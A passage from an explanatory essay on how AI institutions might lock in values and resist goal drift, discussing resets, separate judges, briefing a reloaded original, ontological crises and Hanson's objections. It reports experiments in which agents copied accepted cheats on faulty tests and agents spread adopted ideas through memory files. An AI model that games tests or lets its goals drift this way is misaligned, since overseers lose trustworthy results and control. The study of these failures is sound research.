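Resetting worked better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. But in the share-trading tests, many models continued the drift when they inherited a full record of past decisions, so how well a reset works seems to depend on what the new copy receives.

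The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good record in one setting may not hold in another.

Ideas can also survive resets if agents write them into saved files. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that AI agents adopt and pass on. In one harmless example, an agent devoted to whales messaged others that were supposed to be writing software. They started a project to preserve whale sounds and recorded it in their memory files. Harmful ideas spread less readily, the most advanced models were mostly less susceptible, and a brief warning in the instructions gave almost complete protection. The researchers consider the risk real but currently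 limited.

These results favour having judges decide separately, from separate records, before comparing verdicts. Finnveden and colleagues want copies to discuss hard questions, which could expose a mistake or spread it. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models that judged whether answers were correct, no debate did better than its strongest participant did alone.

### Telling the original about a changed world

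Someone still has to brief a freshly loaded copy of the original system before it can judge, and the briefing could cause its goals to drift. Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that this has happened.

The clearest sign of drift is that the briefed system's wishes plainly contradict values the original stated unambiguously. Another is that a less informed copy, given a short but faithful summary of what the briefed system wants, is confident that the briefed system has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Drift is also likely if the verdict depends on something the system itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

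The medieval church lawyer who had to rule on a savings account could hear two accurate descriptions of it that led to opposite rulings. Under this proposal, several copies of the lawyer would hear the descriptions in different orders. If the copies disagreed, the institution would know that the ruling depended on the briefing, but not which ruling the church of 1179 would have wanted.

An institution that always sided with the less informed copy would reject some sound conclusions. The lawyer, for example, would be appalled to hear only that the church now allows interest, but might approve after learning about inflation. If the institution instead kept explaining until the copy agreed, it might be talking the copy out of its values.

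A briefing can also mislead the original without containing anything false. Experienced systems would probably write it, and they are the most likely to have drifted. A system that no longer gave weight to one of the founders' rules might leave out evidence that somebody was breaking it. Briefings from several systems would help if those systems had drifted in different directions, but not if they had all drifted the same way.

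Finnveden and colleagues say that if the copies could not settle a question, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best. It could also build simpler systems to recognise the troublesome information and keep it away from the others.

Formation Research, which aims to prevent harmful lock-in, treats restarts as a way to end it. If an AI ruler had to restart regularly, its goals would return to an earlier state that no longer fitted the world, and others might take control while it caught up. This proposal is speculative and depends on the whole ruler restarting at once. Finnveden and colleagues would reset some systems while others kept the institution running. That avoids a gap in control but leaves the systems that have been learning longest in charge during the reset.

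### When the concepts behind a goal change

Even an honest, complete briefing may describe a world in which the original goal no longer has a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an AI that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal refers to.

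The word "ontology" here means a system's model of what exists. De Blanc's approach is to translate each state in the new model into the old model's terms and then apply the old goal. If $\phi(o \mid n)$ is the probability that new state $n$ corresponds to old state $o$, and $U(o)$ is the value the goal gives to $o$, then the new state's value is

$$U_{\text{new}}(n) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid n)\,U(o).$$

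A computer searches for a translation between the agent's old and new models that makes their predictions of movements and observations match as closely as possible. In de Blanc's test, an agent's model is a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

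The new middle position corresponded about equally to the second and third of the four old positions. This makes no difference to an agent that wants to stand at the end of the corridor. But if the goal had been to stay in the left half, meaning the first two old positions, the new middle position would have a value of about 0.5. The old model had no middle position, so the designer never decided whether the middle counted as part of the left half, and the calculation can't supply that decision.

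de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. A goal such as preserving democracy would be far harder to translate than a position in a corridor. De Blanc also considers defining the goal by the agent's own sensory inputs, which would not change with its theories. The trouble is that people want the agent to change the world, and an agent that cared only about its inputs might manipulate those instead.

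Error correction can't solve this problem, because the stored goal is undamaged. Reloading the original system doesn't solve it either, because its goal is expressed in the old terms and it must learn the new ones before it can assess the new situation. Finnveden and colleagues cite de Blanc's paper and call shifting concepts an especially difficult source of drift.

### An argument that fools every copy

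In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one commenter described a failure that resets and votes could both fail to prevent. In the commenter's scenario, a civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only happiness and suffering matter, and is filling space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. An AI then finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw that is widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, and the new design maximises something other than happiness.

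A fresh copy of the original would have the same flaw, so it would accept the argument too. Most of the systems, perhaps all of them, would vote for the new design, and presenting the evidence in a different order might not change the result. They would all still be trying to produce happiness, but they would fail.

The civilisation could instead lock in one design of hedonium. The commenter replied that the original design might already be flawed, and that another bad argument could persuade the systems to pursue it disastrously.

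Finnveden broadly agreed. It is an open question how reliably a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values would do so. Finnveden suggested repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many different people or AI systems review it. Finnveden's best guess was that competent civilisations aiming for correct answers would probably reach them, at least where correctness is well defined. Success would depend on some reviewers not sharing the flaw they need to catch, and the studies of AI judges suggest that even models from different companies may share too many flaws for this to be easy.

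The paper's other option is to forbid any reasoning that might lead to drift, which would halt progress in philosophy. The commenter asked how a filter could reliably recognise such reasoning. Finnveden answered, "By being unreasonably conservative." Most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. Finnveden added that this seemed like a bad idea.

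Such a ban could prevent the hedonium error by stopping anyone from considering the new design, but it would also stop the civilisation from discovering that its original values were mistaken. The commenter doubted that technology and philosophy could be kept apart, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. An institution could also stop developing technology, but Finnveden and colleagues note that it might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable in one or two billion years.

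The commenter also questioned the focus on feasibility. If the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than the method's feasibility.

### Why Hanson doubts that values will stay fixed

Hanson's case against MacAskill rests on firms, nations and software, which can outlive people but still change. People also change their values within a lifetime. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson adds that some people expect AI systems to have "value modularity", meaning that their values would sit in a separate part that learning didn't change. He sees many good reasons to doubt this.

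The experiments on current models partly support Hanson. Vaid's agents had the rule against cheating in their instructions, a separate text that experience didn't change, but most of the agents that saw an accepted cheat broke the rule. Keeping a goal in a separate place doesn't ensure that the rest of the system will follow it.

However, Finnveden and colleagues designed their proposals for AI systems that may lack modularity. Firms and nations have never been able to use most of these methods. A company can't reload a saved copy of its founder to interview a new chief executive, or restore its staff each morning to their state when hired.

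Software is a more useful comparison because people can restore it exactly. Old programs often stop working because the machines and other programs around them have changed, but the version of Unix recovered from the Utah tape still runs in an emulator after more than 50 years. A stored original could likewise stay the same indefinitely. Hanson's point applies better to systems in use, which people keep modifying because the world keeps changing.

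Finnveden and colleagues also question the comparison with human values. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes helped their ancestors. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could try to leave out these causes of change. That may become possible, but Vaid's agents changed their behaviour after seeing what their teammates had got away with, although nobody had deliberately trained them to. Vaid suggests that models may learn to conform from the human writing they train on.

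Hanson also doubts whether any single power could take over and impose its values. Immortal beings might keep competing, and even a power that ruled Earth would probably face aliens in roughly a billion years. MacAskill answers that advanced technology could let a dominant power prevent rebellion and outside interference. Finnveden and colleagues agree with Hanson that aliens could end a lock-in, and consider them the most likely thing to disrupt one that has otherwise succeeded. But aliens arriving in a billion years would not prevent the million-year lock-in they are most confident about.

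Finnveden and colleagues think it only "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. They give the same estimate for a society lasting trillions of years without meeting aliens, but say their arguments more robustly support a probability of at least 20%. MacAskill writes that an AI-enforced constitution "could operate indefinitely" but gives no probability that its goal would drift. These judgements are based on argument rather than trials of the whole scheme.
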